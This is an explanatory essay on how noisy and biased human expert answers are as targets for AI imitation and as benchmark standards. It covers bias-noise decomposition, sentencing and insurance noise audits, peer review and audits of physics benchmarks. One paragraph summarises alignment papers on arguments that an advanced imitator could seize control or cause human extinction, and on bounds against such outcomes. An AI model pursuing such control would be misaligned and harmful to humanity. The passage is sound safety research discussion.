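# How noisy and biased human reference solutions are as targets for AI imitation and comparison

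## What is a human reference solution, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A human reference solution is an answer, worked solution or decision by a human expert that an AI system learns to reproduce or has to match in a test. Examples include a translator's sentence and a physicist's answer to a research problem. Experts disagree with one another, change their own answers from one week to the next, and are sometimes wrong on hard problems, yet developers often treat their answers as the truth. How much this matters for an AI system depends on the kind of error and on how the system uses the answer.

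Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists for *TheoPhysEval* and gave them to AI agents. One problem asks for the "Page time" of a certain model black hole, roughly when the entanglement between the hole and its radiation stops growing. An earlier paper had solved a similar problem in five-dimensional spacetime. To get the new answer, a person has to find that paper, rework its equations for four dimensions, expand the solution in a series near the points where the equations become singular, and then run a "shooting" routine, which tries starting values until the solution fits at the far end. This took Suvrat Raju, who had co-written the earlier paper, about a day. The reference solution is the single number that results, and an agent passes if its number agrees.

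Several of the experts' solutions in this collection were wrong. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, failed one problem but at first seemed to have failed several others too. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the physicists about these, the physicists found subtle errors in their own work. After they corrected the errors, the agent's answer was right in every such case.

### Targets and standards

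Raju's number served as a standard for judging an AI's answer. The organisers had asked contributors to keep their solutions unpublished so that the agents would have to work them out. In other settings, AI systems are trained to imitate the human answer. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, called imitation a dominant way of training machine learning systems, even though few researchers describe their work that way. Object recognition systems, for example, copy human labellers, and transcription systems copy human transcribers. Imitation is also part of today's language models. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all the leading ones as reinforcement-learning agents (systems trained on rewards) with a penalty for straying too far from a "base policy" that only predicts.

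A mistake in the reference has different effects in training and scoring. A system trained on a wrong answer learns to give it, while a system scored against a wrong answer loses a mark for being right and gains one for repeating the expert's mistake. The same reference can also serve both roles, because developers may reward a model during training for matching an answer key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule). They warn that optimising for scores on flawed benchmarks can reinforce incorrect behaviour and penalise correct reasoning.

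Sometimes the standard is a level of performance, usually called a human baseline, rather than a single answer. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task with the same computing and time budgets, and used the best attempt as the baseline. Such a baseline depends on how many people tried, since the best of five attempts will tend to beat the best of two.

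Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people want, have also wanted to base an AI's behaviour on a human's for safety. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends this idea against six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had, so a system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of anybody. Their earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), describes a learner that asks the demonstrator for more data when it is unsure. It proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability under the imitator has an upper bound. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists imitation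 among the possible routes to alignment but notes that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. Related proposals include approval-directed agents, HCH and amplification. The deliberator is the person whose considered answer such a proposal takes as the standard for the AI, so any errors in that answer become part of the standard.

### Bias and noise

Most of the vocabulary for these errors comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, their introduction to the book, describes teams of five friends at a shooting arcade, each team sharing one rifle. If a team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, the team is biased, and one can guess where a sixth shot would go. If the shots land all over the target, the team is noisy. On the University of Chicago podcast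 Big Brains, Sunstein illustrates bias with a scale that shows five pounds too much every morning.

Bias is the average error of a set of judgments, and averaging more judgments of the same kind does not reduce it. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgments of the same case. Measuring either requires a comparison with other judgments or with ground truth, which is the correct answer as established independently of the person being assessed.

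An example with small numbers shows how the two combine. A task truly takes 10 hours. Four experts, asked beforehand, estimate 13, 17, 9 and 17. Their mean is 14, so the bias is 4. The estimates differ from their own mean by −1, 3, −5 and 3; the squares of these are 1, 9, 25 and 9, and the average of the squares, the noise variance, is 11. The errors against the true 10 hours are 3, 7, −1 and 7, with squares 9, 49, 1 and 49, whose average is 27. This last figure is the mean squared error, and it equals 16 + 11:

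mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

The identity always holds because each expert's error is the bias plus that expert's distance from the group mean. Squaring this sum gives the bias squared, the distance squared, and a cross term of twice the bias times the distance. The distances add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel in the average. Bias and noise therefore both add to the mean squared error. If the four experts all agreed on 14 hours, the mean squared error would fall from 27 to 16, and if they kept their scatter but centred it on 10, the error would fall to 11.

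Noise also has parts, but we need more than one task to see them. Suppose the same four people estimate a second task, which actually takes 20 hours.

| | Task A (truly 10 hours) | Task B (truly 20 hours) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 13 | 27 | 20 |
| Boris | 17 | 27 | 22 |
| Chloe | 9 | 19 | 14 |
| David | 17 | 23 | 20 |
| Mean | 14 | 24 | 19 |

On task B the bias is again 4 and the noise variance again 11. Much of the scatter is level noise, which arises when some judges are on average higher, harsher or more lenient than others. The four people's averages differ from 19 by 1, 3, −5 and 1, and the mean of the squared differences is 9, so level noise accounts for 9 of the 11. The other 2 come from Anna and David. Anna's estimate is two hours lower than her general level would suggest on task A and two hours higher on task B, and David's estimates show the reverse. If they would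 do the same on similar tasks, this is pattern noise, which arises when a judge reacts to particular kinds of case in a stable personal way.

*Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) gives examples from oncology. Level noise arises when one oncologist outlines larger target volumes than a colleague on every scan, and pattern noise arises when oncologists respond inconsistently to particular tumour subtypes. Level noise also appears when people grade AI output. For *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators independently scored the same 168 images, and their average scores ranged from 0.82 to 1.26.

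Anna's two hours might also have been a matter of the day. She may have been tired, or have just finished a job that went well. Occasion noise is scatter between one person's judgments of the same case at different times, and a table with one estimate per person and task cannot separate it from pattern noise. Wahid and colleagues follow the book in counting it as a part of pattern noise. Keeping it apart is more useful for AI training, and the split then reads:

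noise variance = level variance + pattern variance + occasion variance

### What a system learns from one person

Now suppose a system learns only from Boris, whose estimates are 7 hours too high on both tasks. Four of those hours are the group's bias and three are his own level, but his answers alone can't separate the two, however many he gives. A system trained only on David learns that task B takes 6 hours longer than task A, when the true gap is 10, so it picks up his pattern noise along with his level. Differences that appear as scatter when the four experts are compared become a fixed error in a system trained on only one of them, with the same effect as bias. Only occasion noise still appears as scatter, because it changes from one answer to the next.

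Chloe would have been a lucky choice, because each of her estimates is off by only one hour. But nobody could have known to pick her without the true durations, and her estimates look odd next to the others. Relying on one person hides the disagreement but doesn't reduce the expected squared error, which is still 27 if the developer picks one of the four at random.

Statistical bias can be confused with psychological bias, which is a mechanism in the mind, such as a tendency to cling to the first number one hears. Wahid and colleagues explain that a psychological bias produces statistical bias when most people share it, because it moves the average, but adds to the noise when it takes different forms in different people.

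### Shared and idiosyncratic errors

Many reference solutions are derivations or verdicts, so their error can't be measured as a squared distance from the truth. It helps to classify their errors by how many experts would make them. A shared error is one that many experts make on the same case, so they agree on a wrong answer. An idiosyncratic error, such as a dropped minus sign, is peculiar to one person or occasion.

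The Page-time problem shows how solvers can come to share an error. When allowed to search the web, two of the five AI agents that Chandra and colleagues tested copied five-dimensional formulas from the earlier paper without making the changes needed for four dimensions. A hurried human reader of that paper could make the same mistake. By contrast, a second solver would have had no particular reason to repeat the sign error that one agent made early in a set of linked problems and carried through the rest of its answers.

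Shared error is similar to bias, but averaging over cases can hide it. Suppose the four experts overestimate one task by 4 hours on average and underestimate another by 4. The average error across all eight estimates is zero, so pooling them would show no bias. But the group is still 4 hours off on each task, and asking more people of the same kind would not reduce that error. Bias has to be calculated for each case before anyone can say that a group of experts has none.

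### When a difference is not an error

All of this assumes that the experts were answering the same question and that it had one right answer. In Nesterak's interview, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman defines noise as "unwanted variability" and gives film reviewers as a case in which variety is welcome. Professional judgment lies between fact and taste. *Noise*, as quoted in Hai-Jew's *Book review* (2023), calls it a matter of "bounded disagreement", meaning that competent people are expected to differ somewhat. How much they may acceptably differ is itself a judgment. The error equation does not apply to purely evaluative judgments because it requires a true value.

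Even in physics, a difference in method can look like an error. One benchmark question in the audit by Ansari and colleagues asked for the ground-state energy of a standard model of interacting spins, but did not specify which of two common conventions defined the coupling strength. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, and a physicist could use either without making a mistake. The auditors fixed the question by specifying the convention. The time estimates above could have the same problem. If Boris included the time for writing up and Chloe did not, then 17 and 9 are estimates of different quantities.

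*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates errors in language-data labels from legitimate variation by the reason behind each label. A label is an error if it results from carelessness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface, but not if it reflects ambiguity in the task or a real difference between people. The paper cites a finding that over 30% of the examples in two datasets of human preferences between AI answers contain disagreement, and that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Much of what a developer might remove as noise in such data is therefore probably information about what different people want. Other major preference datasets can't be checked for this because each example has only one annotator's label or a single consensus label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a set of labels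 is consistent with one shared truth or several individual ones, which a developer could use to decide when merging the labels makes sense.

When an alignment proposal aims to do what one deliberator would want on a question of value, another person's different answer does not show that the deliberator is wrong. But if the deliberator approves a plan on Monday and rejects the same plan on Friday, having learnt nothing in between, at least one of those answers fails to express a settled view. This inconsistency, called occasion noise, is an error even when the deliberator's own considered view is the only standard for a correct answer.

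### What can be measured

Without ground truth, one can measure the scatter of a set of estimates but not their bias. The estimates 13, 17, 9 and 17 hours have a noise variance of 11 however long the task really takes, but their bias is zero if it takes 14 hours and 4 hours if it takes 10. Measuring scatter is enough for a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to many of its staff and looks at how much their answers vary. Researchers have done this with insurance underwriters and sentencing judges. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to AI tests by arranging annotators and questions in a grid like the table above. Occasion noise is harder to measure because it requires repeated judgments of the same case. People who recognise a problem tend to repeat their earlier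 answer (the book, quoted in Hai-Jew), so they look more consistent than they are.

Measuring bias in human answers requires an independent source of truth. A time estimate can be compared with how long the task actually took, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. But the "ground truth" of a benchmark is often just an earlier human answer. Kejriwal and colleagues mention a test of social common sense on which people score 90% or lower against an answer key that other people wrote. They are reluctant to call the answers that don't match the key wrong.

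A second expert who derives the answer independently gives better evidence, though an error both experts make can survive this check too. The corrections in *TheoPhysEval* were one-sided because the organisers looked more closely at reference solutions when the agent's answer disagreed with them. If an expert and the agent had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and the agent would have passed.

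## How much do experts differ on the same case?

Most organisations never see their experts disagree, because each case usually goes to only one of them. A noise audit reveals any disagreement by having several people judge the same case independently.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), a magazine article published five years before the book of the same name, describes audits at two financial companies. Managers wrote realistic case files, and staff spent about half a day putting a dollar value on two to four of them. Everyone worked on the same day so that no one could hear about the exercise beforehand, and the organisers did not reveal that they were studying consistency. About 70 people took part at one company and about 50 at the other.

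Kahneman and colleagues measured scatter by comparing the answers of every pair of employees on every case. If one employee says $600 and another says $1,000, they differ by $400, which is 50% of their average of $800. The executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the average was 48% in the first company and 60% in the second. Experience made little difference, with averages of 46% and 62% among people with at least five years in the job.

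The book's best-known example is an audit of an insurance company, in which 48 underwriters set premiums. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that the median difference between two underwriters' prices for an identical policy was 55%, and that for claims adjusters' payouts it was 43%. Around an average premium of $10,000, a 55% difference means quotes of $7,250 and $12,750, so the higher quote is 76% above the lower one. About half of the pairs were further apart than that. The 55% is usually compared with an expected 10%, which would mean quotes of $9,500 and $10,500. The 10% was the median answer when 828 executives from many industries were asked for the book how much similar experts differ, according to a review on Econlib.

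For the sentencing study, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 US federal judges in 1979 and showed them 16 invented cases, each consisting of seven facts. One offender was a bank robber aged 18 to 24 with no criminal record, who had followed the lead of others and pleaded guilty. The judges named the time each offender should actually serve, and the mean across the 208 judges in the analysis was seven years. According to Sibony and Sunstein's summary of *Noise*, two randomly chosen judges differed on the same case by an average of 3.5 years, half the mean sentence.

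Some expert judgment is less noisy than this. Kahneman and colleagues expect strong chess players to agree closely about a position, because the players have practised for years with quick, clear feedback, which underwriters and judges rarely get.

### The same expert twice

Two experts disagree partly because each of them can judge the same case differently at different times. Researchers measure this inconsistency by slipping a case the expert has already judged into a later batch.

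Software estimates are among the least stable. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (Grimstad and Jørgensen, 2007), seven professionals estimated 60 tasks over three months, and six of the tasks appeared twice. The two estimates a professional gave for the same task differed by 71% on average, though the sample was small. The correlation between first and second estimates was still about 0.7, because a person who changes an estimate from 10 hours to 17 can still rank that task below one of 100 hours.

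In medicine, Kahneman and colleagues cite pathologists who assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice. Their two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.61. If the ratings are equally spread on both occasions, 61% of their variance repeats and the other 39% is occasion noise. In *Our Noisy Minds*, a Hidden Brain podcast interview, Kahneman says that radiologists also often change their diagnoses when they see an image again without being reminded that they have seen it before.

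Fingerprint examiners are more consistent. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners, each on 25 pairs of prints they had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their match decisions and 90% of their non-match decisions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", and few went from a match to a non-match.

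Inconsistency within each person limits how far two people can agree. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, give an approximate formula for this, from a research tradition that models how people weigh the facts of a case:

agreement ≈ G × R₁ × R₂

Agreement here is the correlation between two experts' judgments of the same cases. R₁ and R₂ are the correlations between each expert's judgments and the formula that best reproduces them, and G measures how similar the two formulas are. Doherty and Roose fitted such formulas to the judgments of 16 insurance managers assessing job applicants, and R ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. If two managers at the top of that range had exactly the same policy (G = 1), their judgments would still correlate at only 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Experts can therefore disagree a good deal even when they share a policy. However, some of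 what the formulas miss may be skilled use of unusual combinations of facts, in which case R understates a manager's consistency.

### One question, many research teams

Premiums and prison terms are single numbers. Research requires experts to make more decisions, such as which data to exclude and what to adjust for, and scientists have also measured how much experts differ on this kind of work.

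In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant tendency to give dark-skinned players more red cards. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation.

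Brain imaging involves a longer chain of such decisions. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. For each hypothesis, about a fifth of the teams on average disagreed with the majority. Some teams reached opposite conclusions even though their intermediate maps of brain activity were similar.

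In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues tried to record every analytical choice and trace disagreement back to those choices. They had 73 teams use the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The choices identified explained less than 5% of the variance in the numerical results.

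Not all of this disagreement is error. The teams analyzing the football data used 21 different combinations of adjustments, and an estimate that adjusts for a player's position answers a slightly different question from one that doesn't. But a reader who sees only one team's answer can't tell how much it depends on that team's choices.

Peer review is another open-ended judgment, and the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, have audited it twice. In 2014 they sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran that experiment and returned to it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. In the repeat in 2021, with 882 papers, they disagreed on 23%, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process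 Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

The committees agreed on three papers in four, but most of that agreement was on rejections. If each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 24, then they both accept 12 papers, and each accepts another 12 that the other rejects. Half of each committee's accepted papers would be rejected by the other. This is roughly what happened in both years. Two committees choosing at random would disagree on about 36 papers, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations.

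### Rating an AI's research plans

The same difficulty arises when experts judge the work of AI systems. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had six AI models plan a study of which lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. The models produced 21 plans, some with the help of a package of research instructions and tools. Two experts rated all the plans on a seven-point scale without knowing which plan was which.

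Yao and colleagues measured agreement by the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the plans. The ICC is 1 if the plans differ and the raters always give a plan the same score, and 0 if two ratings of one plan are no closer than ratings of two different plans. The experts' ICC for overall quality was −0.15.

An ICC estimate can be negative, even though the share of variance it estimates cannot. This happens if one expert rates four plans 5, 6, 5 and 6, and another rates them 6, 5, 6 and 5. The experts never differ by more than a point, but every plan averages 5.5, so the ratings don't show which plan is better, and the formula gives a negative number. If the plans had ranged from terrible to excellent, one-point differences would barely have lowered the ICC.

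Something like this probably happened here. The two experts differed by only 0.67 points on average, but the plans were also close in quality, with those made using the package averaging 5.50 and the others 5.11. These ratings therefore cannot establish a benefit of 0.39 points, as Yao and colleagues, who work for the package's maker, acknowledge. The result doesn't mean that experts cannot tell a good research plan from a bad one. The study's non-expert reviewers had an ICC of 0.11 for quality and 0.45 for perceived risk.

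### Do invented cases exaggerate the scatter?

Clancy and colleagues warn that their figures indicate that judges disagree, but don't precisely measure how much they disagree in real sentencing. A judge who reads seven facts on a card has to imagine the rest, so two judges may imagine different offenders. Their decisions also have no consequences for a real person.

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) gave 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont 20 real presentence reports (the background files that probation officers write for the court) with names and places changed. For one extortion case, the sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether to imprison the offender, and in 12 the disagreement remained even without the five harshest and five mildest sentences.

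Partridge and Eldridge considered the lack of real consequences a serious worry, since a few judges had returned unlawful sentences. They expected fewer careless answers where judges had plenty of experience, so they looked separately at how judges with more than five years on the federal bench sentenced eight cases involving common offences. The spread was about the same. They also pointed out that the experiment hid some disagreement, because every judge read the same report, while in practice different probation officers write up similar offenders differently. On the other hand, early release shrinks the differences in time served. In the extortion case, the earliest parole dates ranged from 1 year to 6⅔ years into the sentence.

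Many courts assign cases to judges at random, so judges in the same court get similar cases and their actual sentences can be compared. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) estimated how much two judges' average sentences differed within the same court office. The expected difference was 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986 and 1987, based on 12,575 cases and 154 judges. It fell to 11% after national sentencing guidelines were introduced.

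These percentages measure only level noise, so they aren't directly comparable to the much larger 50% from the interviews. Two judges could disagree about every defendant and still have the same average. For a fairer comparison, the interview study's variance figures imply that two judges' averages over the 16 cases typically differed by nearly three years, if the averages follow a bell curve. That is about 40% of the mean, more than twice the 17% found in court. The gap may be partly because Anderson and colleagues compared only judges in the same office, although Partridge and Eldridge found that differences within districts were much larger than those between them. The invented cases probably exaggerated level noise, perhaps by a factor of two.

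High stakes and a detailed case file do not remove the disagreement, however. *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, a study from Cambridge, uses a Polish examination for future judges. The candidates, who were not yet experienced judges, spent 390 minutes on a sentencing task that affected their careers. The University of Cambridge reports that for an identical theft, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. At these rates, two randomly chosen candidates would pick different types of punishment about 60% of the time.

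### Is pattern noise the largest part?

Sibony and Sunstein write that pattern noise is in many cases the largest source of noise. Their book, as quoted by Econlib, calls noise "mostly a product not of level differences but of interactions", meaning the ways particular judges respond to particular defendants. This claim can be checked against one of the book's main examples, a study by Clancy and colleagues, who divided the variance in each part of the judges' sentences as follows.

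| Source of variance | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| The judge's overall level | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Interactions, mostly between judge and case | 34% | 44% | 58% |

Interactions are larger than differences in judges' overall levels for prison time and fines, but not for supervised time. The 34% for prison time includes occasion noise as well as pattern noise in the strict sense, because each judge sentenced each offender only once. A system trained on one judge would not learn occasion noise as a fixed error.

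The published figures allow a rough separation of stable pattern noise from random scatter. Of the 34 points, 22.8 come from judges reacting differently to six features of the cases: 11.7 from the type of offence, 4.8 from the criminal record, 2.3 from the sum of money, and between 1.0 and 1.5 each from the offender's age, role and plea. Sixteen cases allow fifteen independent comparisons, and random scatter would spread evenly over all of them. The six features account for six of these comparisons. The other nine account for the remaining 11.2 points, about 1.2 each, which is close to the figures for age, role and plea. Deducting 1.2 points of scatter from each of the six features leaves about 15 points of stable pattern noise, compared with about 20 points of level noise after the same deduction.

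Fifteen points is a minimum, since some of the remainder may reflect judges' stable reactions to other features of the case, such as the use of a weapon. But in this study, pattern noise exceeds level noise only if it includes variation that might not recur if the same judge saw the case again.

Partridge and Eldridge's fuller files give the book more support. Nearly all of their judges were severe in some cases and lenient in others, and Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the few who were consistently severe or consistently lenient contributed little to the disparity. They found no pattern that explained the rest, so it is unclear how much of it was stable. Only repeated judgments of the same files could settle this, and neither sentencing study collected them.

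### Noise or a difference of opinion

The largest stable difference between judges in Clancy and colleagues' data was in how they treated the two types of offence, bank robbery and fraud. The judges disagreed about how serious white-collar crime is compared with common crime. They also disagreed about the main goal of a sentence, such as deterrence or rehabilitation. When interviewers asked, a majority named the same goal in only three of the 16 cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender away from the public tended to give longer terms, and those who hoped for rehabilitation tended to give shorter ones. The judges named their goals after choosing the sentence, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

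Doherty and colleagues object to calling such differences noise. They describe what the book calls stable pattern noise as a "judgment policy" that reflects a person's goals, training and experience, and they think it often rests on an honest difference of opinion. This may be little comfort to a defendant, whose sentence still depends on which judge is available. But it matters for reference solutions, because a developer who takes one judge's sentences as the target also adopts that judge's view of what punishment is for, and asking the judge to take more care would not change that view. The objection is weaker for insurance premiums, where the eventual claims give some indication of which price was too low.

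Experts don't always know that they hold different policies. In 2005 the US agency that regulates commercial lorries and buses brought together investigators who had been imposing different fines for identical violations. The investigators first set fines for a series of test cases independently, as in a noise audit, and the extent of their disagreement surprised them. Advisers, including one of Doherty's co-authors, then worked out how much weight each investigator gave to factors such as culpability and past conduct, and showed them the results. After several rounds of discussion and field trials, the investigators agreed on a common formula, which the agency put on their laptops.

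## How often are experts' solutions to hard problems wrong?

The sentencing studies could measure only how much judges disagreed, because nobody can prove which sentence was right. A physics problem usually has one correct answer, so when two solutions disagree, a careful third person can look for the mistake. Much of the recent evidence on experts' errors comes from checks like this on AI benchmarks.

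When a model's answer is marked wrong, the answer may be incorrect. If it isn't, the test has one of three faults. The reference solution may be wrong because the expert who solved the problem made a mistake. The question may be ill-posed, meaning that it leaves out something the solver needs, contradicts itself or allows several answers. Or there may be a grading error, where the marking procedure rejects a correct answer that agrees with the reference.

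The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues contains examples of each. One question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector without giving a distance or a speed, and the answer key lists 33 nanoseconds. In a problem about a rope tied around three balls, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the reference was √6P/18. These are equal, but the benchmark's software gave the model zero because it scores answers by how similarly they are written.

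It can be hard to tell a wrong reference solution from an ill-posed question. One item concerns a particle on a spring with friction. According to the answer key, a lightly damped particle can never return to its resting position sooner than one with "critical" damping, the least friction that prevents it from swinging back and forth. In fact it can, if it is allowed to overshoot that position. The answer is therefore wrong for the question as written, but it would be right if the author meant "settle without overshooting" and left out that condition.

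### The physics audit

A Yale-led team published the audit in September 2026. Physicists were reporting strong results from using AI models in their research, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, and 47% on HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Experts wrote both sets from scratch, along with CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory. The other three benchmarks, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, draw on existing exercises and exams.

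On HLE-Physics and the three public-source sets, the team reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, which meant five failed attempts for HLE-Physics and PHYBench and one for the other two sets. Physics PhD students read the question, the reference solution, the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, then attributed the failure to the benchmark, the grader or the model. They classified it as a "benchmark error" if the reference was wrong or the question was ill-posed, even if the model had also made a mistake.

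On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists checked every question they took on, regardless of the model's answer. Each question went to one faculty member or researcher in the relevant subfield, who was told to outline an approach before reading any reference solution. The specialists repaired faulty questions where they could.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grading errors | Model errors |
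|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 of 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 |

On the three public-source sets, the model caused only 4 of 152 failures, and the benchmark or the grader caused the other 148. Most of those 148 were grading errors, which are unrelated to the quality of experts' solutions. On HLE-Physics, by contrast, the benchmark caused 86 of the 98 failures. The team dropped all 86 questions, leaving 116 of the original 202 in its corrected version. On CMT-Benchmark, it dropped one faulty question and repaired 29 of the remaining 49.

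These counts combine wrong references with ill-posed questions, so they don't measure how often the physicists got an answer wrong. One CMT-Benchmark item had both faults. It asked which of four statements about a model of a magnet were true, but didn't give the number of dimensions or say how to count pairs of neighbouring spins. Its reference answer also left out a statement that the reviewers judged true. The 21 errors in CritPt must all be in the questions, because the auditors never saw the official solutions, which are secret.

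Two auditors reviewed 196 of the failures on the first four benchmarks and disagreed on the labels for 56 of them (29%), which a third reviewer then settled. In 34 of the 56, they disagreed only on whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. On HLE-Physics, 13 disagreements were about whether the benchmark or the model was at fault. Even if the model was at fault in all 13, at least 73 of the 98 failures would still be benchmark errors.

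### Why these shares are not base rates

Benchmark errors made up 88% of the reviewed failures on HLE-Physics. The review covered only questions that a strong model failed five times, so 88% is a poor estimate of the error rate across the whole set. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to the other 104 questions matched the key, and nobody reviewed those. If all 104 are sound, 43% of the set is defective. The true share is probably higher, because a model can match a faulty key by making the same mistake as the expert or by guessing which convention the author had in mind. The same calculation gives a minimum defective share of 13% for PHYBench, 26% for PRISM-Physics and 18% for UGPhysics.

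The figures for CMT-Benchmark (60%) and CritPt (38%) are closer to base rates, because the model's answers did not determine which questions the specialists checked. The team left out 14 CritPt challenges, partly because it could not find enough people with the right expertise. Ansari and colleagues also mention a separate audit by the AI company Anthropic, whose experts corrected 31 CritPt problem statements.

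Removing only failed questions also raises a model's score automatically. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the answer key on 104 of 202 HLE-Physics questions in the audit run, or 51%. Removing the 86 faulty questions leaves the same 104 matches out of 116, or 90%. The model's average over four separate attempts rose from 47% to 79% after the correction. Part of this rise is justified, but a fair clean-up would also have removed faulty questions that the model happened to pass.

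GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on CritPt was 32%. Under the auditors' own procedure, it scored 83% on the 56 original questions, and repairs raised this by only about five points. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. However, the auditors had to derive their own reference solutions, so mistakes in the official ones could also explain some of it.

### One corrected solution, step by step

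One of the HLE-Physics questions has a reference solution that is plainly wrong. An observer sees four distant stars, and the angle between every pair of them is the same. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135° from both. The question asks for the value of

(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄)

for the second observer, where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ the angle between stars 3 and 4.

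A moving observer sees starlight arrive from different directions and with different energies. But special relativity implies that for light from any two stars i and j, the quantity EᵢEⱼ(1 − cos θᵢⱼ) is the same for all observers, where Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the energies each observer measures. We can combine four of these quantities so that the energies cancel:

[(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃)] / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)]

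Each star appears once above the line and once below it, so this ratio is also the same for everyone. For the first observer all the angles are equal, which makes the ratio 1. It must then be 1 for the second observer as well, and rearranging gives

(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄) = (1 − cos 90°) / (1 − cos 135°) = 1 / (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2

or about 0.59. The reference answer was −√2, about −1.41. According to the reviewer, the expert had reached the correct algebraic expression and then slipped in the final arithmetic.

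The negative sign shows that the solution contains an error. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither 1 − cos θ₁₄ nor 1 − cos θ₃₄ can be negative, and nor can their ratio. The expert did the difficult part correctly but made an idiosyncratic error that a few seconds of checking would have revealed.

Some mistakes are harder to spot, such as the subtle errors in the *TheoPhysEval* solutions. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many there were or publish the faulty versions. Many contributors had adapted a problem from one of their own recent papers, so they already knew the material. Two of the 50 problems also didn't fully specify their conventions, so the organisers widened the grading key to accept the conventions the agents had chosen.

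Even the one problem that GPT-6 Astra failed is open to dispute. The task is to find a differential equation that produces a given curve, with no derivative of order higher than 1. The reference equation contains derivatives of order 1/5 and 1/3, and a term that depends on the function's value one unit of time earlier. Chandra and colleagues concede that this stretches the meaning of "differential equation" and might seem unfair. They kept the problem because researchers often have to work from imprecise data. They would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve well, but no agent found one.

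### Humanity's Last Exam beyond physics

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions covering mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. In a July 2025 audit cited by Ansari and colleagues, the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

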